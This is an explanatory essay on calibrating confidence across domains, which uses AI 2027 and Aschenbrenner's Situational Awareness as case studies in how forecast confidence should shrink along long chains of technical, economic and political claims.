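# Calibrating confidence across domains in long AI strategy arguments

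## What does it mean to be well calibrated in one domain but not another?

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. Meteorologists worked out how to measure calibration for weather forecasts, and researchers now apply the same measures to political forecasters, prediction markets and machine-learning systems. A forecaster can be well calibrated on one class of questions and badly calibrated on another. This matters for writing about the future of artificial intelligence because much of it starts with claims about computers and ends with claims about governments, economies and war.

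An AI strategy argument is an argument from claims about AI progress to claims about what societies or governments will or should do. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the contributors, summarizes it. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, and AI far exceeds human ability by early 2028. The US government brings the AI companies into an arrangement similar to defence contracting, China steals the leading American model, an arms race follows, and machines run most of the economy by about 2029.

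Each of these steps is a link in a long argument, with a probability that is conditional on the earlier steps holding. The links belong to different domains. A domain is a class of questions that share methods, evidence and feedback, such as model performance, macroeconomics or relations between states.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a stated probability. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of someone for whom getting soaked is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, and who should therefore take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, this rule stays right even when a better forecaster could have predicted the day's weather much more precisely.

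Calibration is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to those that turn out false.

The Brier score takes in both. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle an argument among meteorologists that had already run for half a century, about what makes a weather forecast good. For a yes-or-no claim, the score in its usual modern form is

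Brier score = (x − y)²

where x is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives 70% to two claims, and one comes true. The first scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.29. Someone who shrugged and said 50% both times would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. The score also rewards honesty, since forecasters get their best expected result by stating the probability they actually believe.

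*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) splits an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency. A low score can therefore come from good calibration, good discrimination or easy questions, and improving one part can make another much worse. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) compared seven image classifiers before and after an adjustment meant to make their probabilities match observed frequencies. On a test with 100 categories, the adjustment removed about nine-tenths of the measured miscalibration but cut the share of pictures classified correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%.

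### A perfect record with two errors in it

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 claims. Sixty are about AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, and forty are about geopolitics.

| Domain | Claims | Came true | Share true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Geopolitics | 40 | 19 | 47.5% | 0.30 |
| Pooled | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0.21 |

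The pooled calibration is perfect because two errors cancel. The forecaster was underconfident about benchmarks, where 85% would have been the right number, and overconfident about geopolitics, where 47.5% would have been right. The geopolitical score of 0.30 is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% to everything. With the right number in each domain, the pooled score would have dropped from 0.21 to about 0.18. All of that improvement would have come from better discrimination, because the pooled forecasts were already calibrated.

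The split could be luck. If each geopolitical claim really had a 70% chance, about 28 of the 40 should have come true, and 19 is about three standard deviations short. That would be strong evidence against luck if the claims were independent, but geopolitical claims rarely are, since one war can make a dozen of them false together. The split could also come from dividing the record in many ways, because some subset will then look bad by chance.

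*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same worry about algorithms that predict, for example, who will repay a mortgage. Such an algorithm can be accurate on average while underrating qualified people in a poor neighbourhood. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group that the predictor could have picked out beforehand from the available data. Groups that can be identified only after the results are in don't count. By that test, it is fair to assess calibration on AI and geopolitics separately, since anybody could have sorted the claims by subject on the day the forecaster made them. In Gopalan and Hu's medical example, a risk model may be calibrated over the whole population and still be off for patients with an unusual history, and a doctor shouldn't use it on those patients.

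Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports results rather like those of the invented forecaster. It analyses a survey in which 421 people, most of them with a few years' experience in AI, made predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast was mostly close on benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. The worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result 82%. The median forecast was proportionally further off on two questions about the wider world. It put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It also put the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem at 2%, when the actual share was about 0.6%.

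Part of the revenue miss came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI estimates that even with a current figure, respondents' expected growth rates would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion at the high end. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, and because the forecasts were single best guesses, they test accuracy, not calibration. Still, the forecasts were too low on revenue and too high on public worry, so no general rule such as "be bolder" would have corrected both. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analyzes millions of prediction-market trades and likewise warns that pooling data across subjects can hide large differences in calibration.

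### What a track record is evidence of

Track records are still probably the best evidence about a forecaster. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), a study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, describes growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. A review summarised in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) ranks accuracy on already resolved questions as the best predictor of a person's accuracy, ahead of intelligence and how often the person updates, and ranks measures of expertise last.

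In the first season of the tournament, questions stayed open for 68 days on average. A good record there is strong evidence of skill on similar questions, but weaker evidence of skill on questions with a different subject or time span.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, have real forecasting records, which they cite in a forum post presenting the scenario. The post describes Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier AI predictions have held up well, and Lifland as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Kokotajlo made those predictions in a 2021 essay, before ChatGPT existed, and Astral Codex Ten calls the essay astonishingly good. It also lists three misses. AI mastered the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, the United States restricted chip exports to China well over a year earlier than he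 predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. Two of the three misses are about governments and society, which suggests he may be less well calibrated there than on AI capabilities, but the list is too short and informal to establish this.

According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of the group's staff finished 10th and 16th among more than 400 forecasters in the 2025 survey. They did especially well relative to others on Cybench and on public concern about AI, so their edge wasn't confined to benchmarks. But every question in the survey ran for about a year, and most were about what models could do, so a top-20 finish is very little evidence that the same people can foresee an arms race.

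Readers tend to conflate the author's general reliability, the support for a particular claim, and the firmness of the prose. Kokotajlo's record is evidence of his general reliability, so it gives readers some reason to take the whole scenario seriously, including the parts where they can't judge the evidence. But support for the claim that China will steal an American model would have to come from evidence about espionage and about security at the AI companies. The evidence for any one claim may be much stronger or weaker than the author's record suggests.

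Firm wording is weaker evidence than either. Astral Codex Ten says that the US government "wakes up in early 2027", with no "perhaps" attached. The next paragraph calls the scenario roughly an "80th percentile fast" one, which means there is about one chance in five that things move at least that quickly. The particular sequence of political events must be less likely than that. The authors state their real confidence right next to the story, which would be unreadable with a hedge in every sentence. But a reader who remembers the story and forgets the caveat will overestimate that confidence.

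### Why some domains teach and others don't

Forecasters learn calibration by finding out when they were wrong. AI benchmarks are close to ideal for this because the scores are public and numerical, and new models appear every few months. A forecaster who expected 88% and saw 81% knows roughly how far off the forecast was.

Claims about world order are hard to test. Many take decades to resolve, and some never do because nobody has said what would count. For example, the short version of *AI 2027* ends with a ruling group whose reign might fairly be called "technofeudalism", and two historians would be unlikely to agree on the date when that came true. Other claims are conditional, such as a prediction about who will hold power if engineers succeed in aligning AI with human wishes, and can't be tested if the condition is never met. Even a one-year question can become impossible to resolve.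 The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could persuade people, but OpenAI abolished the category in April.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. This is useful feedback on speed, but so far it covers only the early part of the scenario and can't test the forecast of an automated economy in 2029.

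Feedback can also arrive sooner for one outcome than for the other. Someone who predicts that a war will start this year may be proved right next month but can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, argue that this gives forecasters who like quick rewards a reason to state probabilities that are too high. They tested this on 202 forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards points as soon as a question resolves. Events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time when they had a fixed date, such as an election, and 17.1% of the time when they could happen at any moment before a deadline. Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the average Brier score for events that could happen at any moment before a deadline and 0.0023 for those with a fixed date.

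The same people were nearly calibrated on one class of question and consistently too high on another. The gap remained when the researchers balanced the topics and compared each forecaster only with themselves, which suggests that the form of the question matters more than its topic. They can't fully exclude some other bias, but forecasts were too low on a small set of questions phrased in the negative, as they would expect if their explanation were right. Strategy claims mostly have the open-ended form, such as a claim that a government will seize a company or that an arms race will begin. Half the forecasts in the data were made less than four months before their question resolved. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow over longer periods, but this remains a conjecture because most of the long-range questions on Metaculus haven't resolved yet.

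### When confidence may carry over

Carry-over of confidence means treating a claim in one domain as more certain because of evidence or success in another. This is sometimes right, because evidence in one domain can bear on another. It would be a clear mistake, for example, to ignore AI progress when thinking about labour markets.

Suppose a writer thinks that a government has a 40% chance of taking control of its leading AI companies if AI can do most software work by 2030, and a 5% chance otherwise. If the writer is 50% sure that AI will be that capable by then, they should put the chance of government control at 22.5%. If strong benchmark results then raise the 50% to 90%, they should raise the chance of government control to 36.5%. Evidence about AI capabilities should change the writer's political forecast because the writer has a view about how the two are connected.

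In the same calculation, complete certainty about the capability would raise the probability of a takeover only to 40%. That 40% has to rest on other evidence, such as what governments have done with strategic industries before, what powers the law gives them and who would resist. A writer with good grounds for 90% confidence in the capability goes wrong by applying the same confidence to the takeover, or by treating years of being right about models as evidence about cabinets and courts. An economist who dismisses a forecast of AI capability because of their own good record with recessions makes the same mistake in the other direction. A long argument contains many such links, and their probabilities multiply.

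How much we can infer about one domain from another depends on how closely they are connected. The 2025 forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised both. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising because both dangers depend heavily on coding and computer use, where the forecasters already expected fast progress. They gave only a 30% chance to a higher rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but OpenAI raised that too. Many had doubted that a chatbot could give novices meaningful help in making such weapons, and coding scores are weak evidence on that question. A single 30% forecast coming true proves nothing by itself about the forecasters' calibration.

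Benchmark scores can be only loosely connected to real-world ability, even when a benchmark's name suggests otherwise. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems, and models now beat its human baseline. But the problems are tidy, with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a high score doesn't show that AI can take over the research. Forecasters who agree about future scores can still disagree enormously about how much those scores reveal about AI's distance from human-level ability. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland, who at the time expected human-level AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away.

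## Where do AI strategy arguments move from one domain to another?

The step from benchmark scores to human-level ability, on which Lifland and Erdil disagree widely, is also the first change of domain in two of the most influential AI strategy arguments. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) moves from trends in computing power to the claim that the US government will take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) covers much of the same ground as a month-by-month story.

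The evidence gets much thinner towards the end of both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner's wording mostly gets firmer as this happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out where their evidence thins, but they narrate in the same flat present tense before and after that point.

### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument has seven links, if economic and military effects count separately.

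| Link | Domain | Main evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving | Computing | Data series | "maybe with a best guess of ~2 OOMs" |
| Human-level AI by 2027 | Model performance | Extrapolation and an analogy with schoolchildren | "strikingly plausible"; "We are on course for AGI by 2027" |
| Automated research leads to superintelligence | Productivity of research | Rough calculation | "should be our mainline expectation" |
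| Explosive growth | Macroeconomics | Growth models, past jumps in growth | "We could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond" |
| Decisive military advantage | Military affairs | Analogy with the Gulf War | "It would simply be no contest" |
| A government project | Politics | Analogies with Covid and the Manhattan Project | "by late 26/27/28 it will be underway" |
| Recommendation | Policy and values | The earlier links | "the United States must win" |

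An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, uses Epoch AI's estimates to show that training compute for leading models has grown by about half an OOM a year, or roughly threefold, for a decade and a half. Algorithms have become more efficient at about the same rate. The efficiency data are best for image recognition, where they cover nine years. He warns that the estimates for language models are less certain because the leading companies have stopped publishing.

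Over four years, those two trends multiply to four orders of magnitude. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 is five, a 100,000-fold increase. The extra factor of ten seems to come from a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he calls only "plausible". Still, this is a forecast based on data, with a range of three to six orders of magnitude.

In the second link of his argument, Aschenbrenner moves from measuring compute to comparing models with people. He argues that GPT-2 was like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-schooler, so another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. He uses "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. But nobody can tell from the compute data how much more computing power a model needs to get from the level of a high-schooler to that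 of a researcher. Aschenbrenner himself calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed", and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, labels this one "Leap of Faith #1". The argument also depends on gains from what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and more time to think, and he admits that these are hard to put on the same scale.

It is hard to tell how confident he is here. "Strikingly plausible" could mean 30%, while "on course" sounds more like 80%. In the next paragraph he writes that "the error bars are large" and that progress could stall if companies run out of training data.

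*From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that about 100 million automated researchers could do a decade's work on algorithms in a year. This depends mainly on whether progress gets harder faster than it supplies new researchers. The paper estimates that algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If ten times the researchers produce algorithms 100 times as efficient, and those algorithms let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, the process is self-reinforcing.

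Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker because computing power also grew about 100-fold over those four years, by his own trend, so some of the progress he credits to researchers presumably came from having more machines for experiments. He acknowledges that limited compute is probably the most important bottleneck, but gives several reasons why automated researchers could use it ten times as well. One is an estimate, which colleagues at AI companies endorsed, that avoiding bugs and wasted experiments would save three to ten times the compute on most projects. These are informed guesses about research by someone who has worked in a leading lab and studied economic growth. "Mainline expectation" is a strong phrase for them, though he also sketches a slower path that takes until 2028 or 2029.

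The growth claim is the best hedged of the later links. He says growth "could" reach 30% a year, and he expects regulation and public resistance to slow it. The military claim is also hedged at first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a lead of one to three years "could mean" an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. A few paragraphs later, a couple of years' lead "would mean complete dominance", even over a nuclear-armed rival.

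Nothing in between justifies the change of verb. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and its weapons were already built and its soldiers trained. To get a comparable lead from two years of superintelligence, research has to speed up as predicted in the third link, and then factories and armies have to keep pace. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's claim that a leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces relies on technologies nobody has built, such as mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles.

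The political link has the firmest wording. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner calls a government project "inevitable". His evidence is that the United States ignored Covid until mid-March 2020 and then appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks, and that it moved slowly on the atomic bomb from 1939 until late 1941 before starting in earnest. The government eventually acted in both cases. To estimate how often alarm leads to action, he would also need cases in which it didn't, and he supplies one himself when he dismisses an AI treaty by asking how the climate treaties have gone.

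"If we are at all right about what we think we are building," he writes, then of course the government will step in. Read charitably, "inevitable" describes this political step on the assumption that the earlier steps happen, and a person can be more confident of a conditional claim than of its condition. But he also gives dates without an "if", such as superintelligence by 2030. To judge how likely the whole story is, a reader has to factor the first chapter's doubts back in.

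He describes his main claim about the project as "descriptive", yet he also argues at length that the project is the only sane option. That second claim requires a comparison with the alternatives and a view about who should hold such power, and trends in computing can't settle either. Kannegieter worries that belief in imminent AGI can justify drastic measures by the state, so the weak links between these claims could have practical consequences.

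### From trend lines to an arms race

Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar journey.

| Link | Domain | Main evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends to the end of 2026 | Computing and model performance | Data series, extrapolation | "substantially more grounded than what follows" |
| Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Model performance | Trend in task length, timelines model | "we have high uncertainty" |
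| Superintelligence, December 2027 | Productivity of research | Model built on estimates | "up to ~5x slower or faster" |
| Job losses and a boom | Economics | Narrative informed by the earlier links | "The stock market has gone up 30% in 2026" |
| Theft of a US model, arms race | Relations between states | Wargames, expert feedback | "The changes come too late" |
| Recommendation | Policy | None | "not a recommendation or exhortation" |

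The early part of *AI 2027* is full of forecasts that anyone can check. In side notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues give benchmark scores for particular dates, such as 85% on Cybench in early 2026. When the scenario reaches the end of 2026, a box in the website version explains why uncertainty grows from there. Up to that point, they mostly extended straight lines. Afterwards, AI speeds up AI research, which bends the lines in ways that are "inherently much less predictable".

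To forecast that stage, they estimate how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shorten that time to allow for help from AI. In their story, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, ten times as fast by June 2027 and about 50 times as fast by September. Each figure depends on the one before, so an early mistake grows in the later figures.

This is much better practice than Aschenbrenner's. Readers can tell from the box where the forecast becomes less certain and roughly by how much. The political forecasts have no such range. A second box describes how Chinese spies could steal the model, with about 25 servers each leaking around 4% of it, but gives no probability that they would try or succeed. Elsewhere, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and the leading company's net approval rating is −35%.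 These numbers look just like the benchmark forecasts but have almost no comparable evidence to support them.

The politics in AI 2027 draw on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The exercises can turn up moves that a lone writer would miss. They are weaker evidence of what a real president would do, since the players know they are in a game about AI. AI 2027's introduction compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, and calls it "impossible".

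Both texts also rely on past success. Aschenbrenner writes that a few hundred insiders predicted recent advances correctly because they trusted the trend lines, though he adds that it remains to be seen whether they are right about the next few years. In presenting *AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten counts a team member's early investment in Anthropic as a successful AI forecast. The investment was a successful forecast, but it has little bearing on forecasts about Chinese espionage.

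### The dispute over the timelines model

The superhuman coder is the best-supported link after 2026 because it rests on a quantitative model. That model starts from work by METR, a non-profit that measures an AI system's time horizon: the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. The quantitative model combines this trend with estimates of the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work.

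Even this link proved weak. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model's roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was to the "superexponential" version, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose the first doubling of an AI's time horizon takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months, which adds up to 60, so the horizon becomes infinite in five years. The starting point hardly matters, because an AI with a one-second horizon reaches infinity on the same day as one with a one-hour horizon, although with steady six-month doublings it would be about six years behind. A curve like this produces an early date almost regardless of the data, so it needs a very good justification, and titotal didn't think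 it had one.

Other complaints were that the supposedly exponential version wasn't exponential either, that some of the most influential inputs had no error bars, and that a published graph didn't come from the model. The authors agreed about the graph. In December 2025 they replaced it on the *AI 2027* website, citing a mistake in how they had generated the original curve.

Lifland had posted an improved model on 8 June, eleven days before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. In July, Lifland and his co-authors added a note that their updates had moved the median date a year and a half later, with 2027 still a serious possibility. They also replied more broadly that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" available, and that publishing it let other people see and criticize their reasoning.

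Other readers were divided in a similar way. The forum post *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the criticism of the growth curve but defends acting on flawed models. Its author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a long response to titotal, praises the critique's substance but argues that requiring every curve to match past data is too strict in places.

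titotal seems to have been right about the curve. The authors have a point as well, because people making plans have to assume some date or other. But being the least bad model is a reason to use it with a very wide range, and it gives no support to any particular year. The forecasters themselves were far apart. The company FutureSearch co-wrote the timelines forecast, and FutureSearch (2025) recalls predicting that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. Lifland's own median, once he allowed for factors outside the model, was 2030.

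titotal claimed expertise only in computational modelling, not in AI, but could still run the code and find the assumption that drove the result. Nobody can run a similar check on other links in the argument, such as a fictional president's decision not to nationalise an AI company.

### One path among many

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specifics is valuable "even if a particular one is unlikely". The AI 2027 website likewise describes the story as one of many possible futures. The unlikelihood of specific details, such as which model China steals and in which month, is therefore not a good reason to criticize the scenario.

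The defence has limits. The authors also call the scenario their "best guess" and say they aim for predictive accuracy, which invites readers to treat it as a forecast. And a single path can't show which details matter. For example, readers can't tell from the story whether the arms race and later events would still happen if China never stole the model.

Many readers seem to have taken 2027 as the prediction. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings" explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post correcting common misunderstandings about its changing timelines. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls the work a "forecast" in the headline and a "detailed fictional scenario" in the text. titotal reported seeing people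 base life decisions on the model.

Two summaries state Aschenbrenner's claims more confidently than he did. He wrote that a jump from AGI to superintelligence in perhaps under a year was "strikingly plausible", but *Situational Awareness Summarized* says AGI "quickly and inevitably" leads there. He also wrote that the government project needn't involve literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing. *Summary of Situational Awareness* says the government "will nationalise" AGI research, and concludes that much current work on regulating AI companies is missing the point. It calls all this "just one story" only in the next sentence, after drawing that conclusion.

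Journalists were sometimes more careful. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned readers that Aschenbrenner relied on "lots of speculation and projection". It then listed its takeaways, starting with "Trust the trendlines".

### How the technical predictions have done

The trend lines have mostly been reliable. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Averaging over single predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, according to the forum version, but AI Futures Project considers 65% more informative. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the group expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. Its later estimate of 70–90% was closer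 to the original scenario.

AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, concedes the error and explains that it made the estimate before METR published a study with contrary evidence. This error matters more than a missed benchmark forecast because everything in the scenario after 2026 depends on the speed-up.

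METR published its latest figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It reported that public models could succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Doubling every four months, the recent rate that Kokotajlo and colleagues cited, would have given 32 hours, while doubling every seven months, the older rate, would have given about seven. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but a forecast based on the older rate would have been too low by a factor of almost four.

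The accelerating curve looks much worse. It implies that by March 2027 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person years. METR now finds that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, public models will reach about 58 hours by March 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028, both at 50% reliability. The scenario concerns a company's internal models, but these would have to be about a year and a half ahead of the public ones to reach even a working year by March 2027.

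Sceptics who expected progress to stop did even worse. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that language models would plateau because they are good only at "shallow" thinking. Instead, the doublings have become faster. On Cybench, the median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI analysed was 20 points too low. By the end of 2025, the best model's score on that benchmark had come close to what Kokotajlo and colleagues expected for early 2026.

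Aschenbrenner describes an older case. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%. Professional forecasters predicted scores for June 2022, and machine-learning researchers were more pessimistic than the forecasters. The actual score was about 50%, above the top of the forecasters' range.

Aschenbrenner's deadline for AGI is the end of 2027, so it is too early to score. He was right that models would soon overtake experts on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), a mid-year forum post, grades his major predictions and finds three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. He had expected open-source models to fall well behind as companies kept their methods secret. By late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were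 Chinese and only some months behind the leaders.

The scorecard is right that this miss matters for the geopolitical half of the essay, because Aschenbrenner's plan depends on America keeping a healthy lead by locking down its laboratories. If Chinese developers can stay within months of the frontier and give their models away, locking down the laboratories gains much less time than he assumed.

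## How much confidence survives a long chain of claims?

Aschenbrenner's argument and *AI 2027* both need several things to happen in turn. To get the probability that they all happen, multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For links L₁ to L₅,

P(all five) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × P(L₄ | L₁ to L₃) × P(L₅ | L₁ to L₄)

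where the bar means "given". This is the chain rule. It holds however closely the links are related, because each figure already assumes everything before it.

Here is an invented argument of this kind, with figures from two writers.

| Link, given the earlier ones | Domain | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most software work by 2030 | Model performance | 90% | 90% |
| AI research runs several times faster | Productivity of research | 90% | 90% |
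| The economy grows much faster | Macroeconomics | 90% | 65% |
| The leading country gains a decisive military advantage | Military affairs | 90% | 65% |
| The US government takes control of the leading AI companies | Politics | 90% | 65% |
| All five | | 59% | 22% |

Writer A is 90% sure of each of the five claims and probably feels about 90% sure of the whole story, but should be only 59% sure. Writer B is 90% sure of the two claims about AI and 65% sure of the other three, where the evidence is thinner. Each of those three is still more likely true than not, but the chance that all three are true is 27%, and the chance that the full chain holds is 22%.

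Neither total is the probability that the government takes control of the AI companies. It is the probability that this happens by this particular route. A government might also do it after a terrible cyberattack, without any economic boom or military lead. Suppose there is a 20% chance of government control if the chain breaks somewhere. For writer B, the total is then

0.22 + 0.78 × 0.20 = 0.38

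and for writer A it is 67%. The probability of the chain is therefore a floor for the probability of its conclusion. If a critic completely demolishes the link about economic growth, writer B should drop to 20%, not to zero.

### Premises with no "given that"

The chain rule needs conditional probabilities, which essays often don't include. A writer may instead turn the last link into a general rule, such as "Washington takes over any industry that could decide a war", and give that rule an unconditional probability. A theorem associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams applies to arguments like this. In a logically valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties, where a claim's uncertainty is 100% minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original proof to Suppes in 1966.

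Suppose writer A restates the argument as five premises of this sort, each at 90%, which together entail the conclusion. The five 10% uncertainties add up to 50%, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 50%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each premise fails in ten. All five premises hold in 50 of the futures if no two fail together, and in 90 if they all fail in the same ten.

Writer B's uncertainties are 10%, 10%, 35%, 35% and 35%, which add up to 125%. Because the total exceeds 100%, the figures allow for at least one premise failing in every possible future. The theorem therefore guarantees the conclusion no probability above zero, even though the argument is valid and every premise is more likely than not. The conclusion may still be probable, but to show that, Writer B would need to specify how the premises are related, for example with conditional figures like those in the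 table.

Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that the worst case is possible when the conclusion needs every premise. Redundancy reduces this risk. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 of them are Democrats, since one wrong answer could make that false. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are, since that would hold even if 29 of the 629 answers were wrong.

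Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. Across 1,000 answers the uncertainties add up to 1,000%, so the sum guarantees no minimum probability for "exactly 629". But "at least 600" is false only if 30 or more of the 629 "Democrat" answers are wrong. A refined version of Adams's theorem gives a premise less weight if the conclusion still follows without it. This limits the uncertainty of "at least 600" to 629 × 1% ÷ 30, or about 21%, however the errors are related.

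Scaling trends are like "at least 600" because they rest on many measurements and one bad benchmark hardly affects them. The later part of an AI strategy argument is usually more like "exactly 629", because every link has to hold and none has a backup. Writers can sometimes make the argument stronger by dropping a link. If a military advantage would be enough to make the government act, writer B doesn't need the economic boom, and leaving it out raises confidence in the chain from 22% to 34% if the other figures stay the same.

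### Dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have argued about the same arithmetic. Alvin Plantinga objected to Richard Swinburne's historical case for the central doctrines of Christianity. As Swinburne explains in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, Plantinga argued that such a case has to first establish the existence of God from general background knowledge and then add further claims. Each added claim multiplies the probability by another factor below one, so the probability of the whole dwindles even if every step is likely.

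Timothy McGrew replied that Plantinga kept the evidence fixed while adding claims. A historian who adds a claim also adds the evidence for it, and that evidence can support the earlier claims too. The whole story can then be more probable, given all the evidence, than its first claim was on the initial evidence. According to Biola University's *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities*, Plantinga accepted this analysis but insisted that his objection applied to Swinburne's original formulation. Swinburne said he had meant the argument McGrew's way all along.

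Writer B's figures illustrate McGrew's point. Suppose someone leaks cabinet papers that are 50 times as likely to exist if the whole chain is coming true as if it isn't. The probability of the chain rises from 22% to 93%, which is above the first link's original 90%. The first link's probability must also have risen to at least 93%, because a chain can never be more probable than one of its links on the same evidence.

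Counting the steps in an argument doesn't tell us how strong it is. In *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, Lydia McGrew (2018) criticizes Thomas Crisp's later attempt to revive Plantinga's principle for trying to judge a concrete argument without weighing the particular evidence.

But the reply helps forecasters less than historians, because someone writing in 2026 can't consult cabinet papers from 2031. Forecasters can use some evidence about the later links, such as existing laws or how governments treated earlier industries. If all the evidence is about computing, however, it stays fixed as claims are added, and Plantinga's arithmetic applies in full.

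### The multiple-stage fallacy

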